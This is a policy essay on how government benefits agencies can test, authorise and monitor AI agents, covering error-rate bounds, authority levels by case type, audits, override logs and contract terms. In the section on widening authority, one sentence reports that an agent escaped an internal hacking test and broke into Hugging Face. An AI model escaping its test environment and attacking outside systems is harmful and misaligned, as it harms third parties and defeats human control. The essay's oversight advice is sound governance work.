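| Cases checked, all correct | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A vendor who shows 20 perfect cases has not ruled out an error rate of one in eight. With 3,000 cases and no errors, an agency can support a claim that the system is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. If there is one error, the agency needs about 4,700 cases to support the same claim, because the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases tested.

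The figure is an average, and errors tend to cluster in unusual cases. If claims with wages from another state make up 1% of the 3,000, the sample contains 30 of them, and 30 correct decisions show only that the error rate for such claims is under 10%. Likewise, if a tenth of the 3,000 decisions were refusals, the agency has checked 300 refusals and can claim only that their error rate is under 1%.

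To find 300 out-of-state claims in a random sample of all claims, the agency would have to check about 30,000. It can instead sample 300 from the out-of-state claims alone and report their result separately. If it does this for ten types of claim, there is a fair chance that at least one of the ten upper limits on the error rate is wrong. To be 95% confident in all ten at once, the agency needs about 530 error-free cases of each type instead of 300.

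These limits also hold only if the checker notices every error, the cases resemble future ones, and the software stays the same. If she notices only 40% of errors, 3,000 cases in which she found none support a limit of 3/(3,000 × 0.4), or 0.25%. If the vendor replaces the underlying language model after the test, the old count no longer applies, and the agency should at least rerun its test cases before it accepts the update.

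An agency doesn't always need an error rate of 0.1%. If staff get 5% of one type of claim wrong and take three months, software that gets 2% wrong and answers the same day would help most claimants. The shadow test measures both error rates, and the agency should compare them separately for refusals and approvals.

### Widening authority by case type

In September 2026 Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, proposed an "authority ladder" for federal agencies in the FedScoop article *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*. The ladder sets the controls on a system according to what the system can reach and change.

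| Level | What the system may do | What the agency needs |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Read approved information and propose an answer, while a person acts | Ordinary rules on privacy, accuracy and review |
| Bounded | Take reversible actions in a narrow setting | Short-lived credentials, minimal access, full logs, approval for anything with more impact |
| Consequential | Change important records, write to outsiders without review, or make decisions with legal or financial effects | Independent evaluation, isolation, constant monitoring, a quick way to revoke access, rehearsed incident response |

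Tsipursky also wants every product to come with an authority statement that lists its credentials, the data and networks it can reach, and the actions it can take without approval. Officials would have to approve each increase in that authority. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes a similar profile for each deployment. A buyer could use such a document to see exactly what a product can access and do without approval, which a word like "autonomous" doesn't specify.

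Tsipursky's main concern is security. In July 2026 an agent escaped from an internal test of its hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in a campaign of roughly 17,600 actions. For a benefits office, the top level is too broad. It covers approving an undisputed claim as well as refusing a disputed one, though the second can do a claimant far more harm. The agency needs to divide it by case type, as in this invented example for unemployment claims:

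| Type of claim | Clean cases checked | Upper limit on errors | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer, undisputed layoff | 3,000 | 0.1% | Approve alone |
| Two employers | 300 | 1% | Prepare an approval for a caseworker |
| Wages from another state | 30 | 10% | Collect documents |
| Employer says the claimant quit | 300 | 1% | Summarise both accounts for an official |

The agent has the same record on the second and fourth types, but the agency gives it less authority over disputed claims because a mistake there is more likely to cause a wrongful refusal. In a similar example from FedScoop, an IT support agent that is allowed to reset passwords should not automatically be able to restore an account that the security team has suspended, even if the technical steps are nearly identical.

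Mondaq's *Keeping AI Agents From Going Rogue* reports that Kate Jones, who heads a forum of British regulators, told a London conference that a new agent is like an apprentice whose work must all be checked. The comparison fits the early stages, but an apprentice who handles easy claims well will usually recognise an unusual one and ask for help. An agency has to test whether an agent will do the same.

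### Monitoring after launch

Amsterdam's model behaved differently on new applications than on old ones, so an agency needs to keep checking after the pilot ends. Experienced staff should review a random sample of automated decisions, including claims the system never flagged. If they check 300 a month and find no errors, the error rate that month was probably under 1%. If an update raised the rate to 2%, they would expect to find six errors, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 400.

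Appeals provide a second source of evidence, but only about people who appeal. For each type of claim, the agency should calculate reversals per 1,000 decisions as well as per 100 appeals. A drop in appeals doesn't necessarily mean that decisions have improved, because people seldom contest a decision when the notice is as vague as Tennessee's Medicaid letters were.

Override logs should record what the reviewer changed, in which direction and why. Someone then has to check a sample of the overrides, because a reviewer can introduce nearly as many errors as she removes. If staff keep overriding the agent on one type of claim and are usually right, the agency can withdraw the agent's authority over that type and let it keep handling the others.

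The agency also needs a plan for returning to manual work, and enough staff to carry it out. Amsterdam could go back to its caseworkers because it still employed them. Suppose an agent decides 1,000 claims a day. At the Californian rate of 24 claims a day per experienced processor, the agency would need about 42 people to replace it. If only ten are left, they can handle 240 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 760 a day once the agent is off. The agency could test its plan by turning the agent off in one office for a day, twice a year.

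### Veterans' hospitals without a channel for AI errors

Staff notice errors that an audit sample misses, but their reports help only if the agency can collect and sort them. US veterans' hospitals could not do this for the AI chat tools they gave staff. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two general-purpose tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which employees could use with patient information. Employees had shared 135 prompts with one another through an internal app. The inspectors classed 79 as clinical, mostly requests to draft medical notes or summarise a patient's care.

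The hospitals' patient safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. This does not show that the tools made no mistakes, because the system had no category for AI errors and medical records carried no label showing that a chat tool had drafted them. A safety manager would probably have filed an AI error under what happened to the patient, for example as a wrong dose.

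The inspectors cite a separate study of AI-written clinical notes that found a 1.5% rate of invented content. Of those inventions, 44% were judged capable of affecting diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The tools also left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences. These figures don't measure the hospitals' own tools, and the inspectors identified a risk but no injured patient. But without labels or a category, the hospitals had no practical way to tell whether their own error rate was higher or lower.

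The department's patient safety centre had asked for an AI category in 2025 but received no decision. After the inspectors issued a preliminary warning in January 2026, the centre planned to add the category and train staff to report AI errors. The department expects to finish its response to the report by April 2027.

Before launch, a benefits agency could set up basic monitoring at little cost by labeling every decision that software makes or drafts and adding an AI category to the form staff already use to report mistakes. Someone outside the project should read the reports and have the power to pause the system, unlike the managers who received staff warnings about Robodebt.

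### What to put in the contract

American federal agencies already have to test some AI systems before they use them. A memo of April 2025 from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, covers "high-impact" uses, where AI is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. As the VA Office of Inspector General lists them, the required practices are:

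- testing before deployment
- an assessment of the likely impact
- continuing checks on performance and harm
- training for the people who use the system
- human oversight and accountability
- a way to appeal or obtain a remedy
- feedback from users and the public

A companion memo covers how agencies buy AI, including how to avoid dependence on one vendor.

Agencies classify their own uses, so similar uses can be classified differently. The veterans' department classified Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact and tested it on that basis. It did not classify its chat tools that way, although staff used them for much the same job. Its leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because chat tools write new text rather than find existing pages. The memo also tells agencies to remove needless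 bureaucracy, and one AI leader at the department described the guidance as pushing risk management down to the lowest reasonable level.

The memos apply to federal agencies, but states run unemployment insurance, Medicaid and food stamps. Some states have their own rules. Jones Walker's *AI In City Hall* (2026) notes that Texas requires state agencies and local governments to adopt minimum standards for AI systems that need heightened scrutiny.

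Under New York's standard contract clauses, called Appendix C-AI, a vendor may not use the state's data to train its models and must tell the state in writing 90 days before it deploys any AI. The state can also insist on an independent audit, according to Sofi (2026), in *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance*. The notice period is long enough for a serious shadow test. It includes about 64 working days, so two people each checking 24 claims a day could check about 3,000.

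The clauses help only if a contract includes them and somebody enforces them. In April 2026 New York announced that it would extend AI Pro, an assistant that runs on Google's Gemini, from 1,200 employees to more than 100,000. Sofi found nothing in the public announcements showing whether the clauses covered AI Pro. The state may also lack full information about its own systems. Zou (2026) reports in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies publicly disclosed AI that could directly affect the public.

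A contract should also define success by what happens to the claimant. Amy Gleason, who runs the US DOGE Service, a federal technology office, asked in November 2026 whether a chatbot was there to answer questions about refunds or to get a valid refund processed. A resolution rate alone does not cover completed tasks, exceptions or whether the system recognises when to call in a person. MeriTalk reports that Gleason wants performance measures to cover all three.

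The contract should require the vendor to supply an authority statement, give notice of every change to the underlying model and let the agency rerun its test cases before the change takes effect. It should name who grades the results and what human baseline they use, as Mondaq recommends. It should also state who pays to repair faults, since Medicaid agencies have paid contractors hundreds of thousands of dollars for a single fix.

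In August 2026 the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, published *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) for state and local agencies. It sets out four principles: define a clear purpose and measure success, provide oversight and ownership, minimise known risks, and create an accessible audit trail. A PeerTA page of the same title (2026), on a federal health department website, recommends the guidance to agencies that run cash welfare. The playbook is mainly for people who build agents for others to use, so a county that buys a finished product would have to turn the principles into questions for the vendor.

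### Whether small agencies can afford it

Many agencies will say they lack the money and staff for such tests. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) supports this claim. It reports on a survey of 33 states and territories in which 56% of the AI officials who responded had no dedicated budget, and 75% named insufficient staffing as one of their biggest problems. County welfare offices probably have even less money and staff for this work.

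At 24 claims a day, one experienced caseworker needs 125 working days to check 3,000 claims. If the post costs $80,000 a year, that comes to about $43,000, less than a tenth of what Kentucky paid for one Medicaid repair. Checking 300 claims takes 12 or 13 days and costs about $4,300. The agency would also have to pay for preparing the test cases, settling disputed answers and connecting the software to its records, which could easily cost more than the checking. The larger test would also take an experienced caseworker away from the queue for six months.

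The objection is strongest where an agent would save little time. A town that issues 500 permits a year might save 20 minutes on each, or about 167 hours a year. Checking 300 permits at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, or 60% of the first year's saving, and the town might have to repeat the test for a new version of the software. A full test makes little sense for such a town. It could use the agent only to prepare drafts and have an employee make the decisions, or not use the agent at all.

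Agencies that buy the same product can also share the work of testing it. If ten counties each check 300 claims and find no errors, each county alone can conclude only that its error rate is probably under 1%, but together they can conclude that their average rate is probably under 0.1%. This works if they use the same version under the same rules. Local governments already exchange contract and policy templates through the GovAI Coalition, a network started by San José. There may be few test results to share yet. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a report by NASCIO, the association of state technology chiefs, counted eight states with agentic AI tools in use. The vendor could also pay for the checking, provided the agency chooses the cases and grades the answers.

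Cressman accepts that small teams can't do everything. Under the guidance, they should start with what matters most for their agent's risks, write down what they have left out and why, and plan to close the gaps later. This is reasonable for a tool that answers questions about office hours. But if a tool can stop a payment, writing down that nobody tested its refusals doesn't help a person who loses her benefit. The agency should have an official decide refusals until it can check a few hundred of them.
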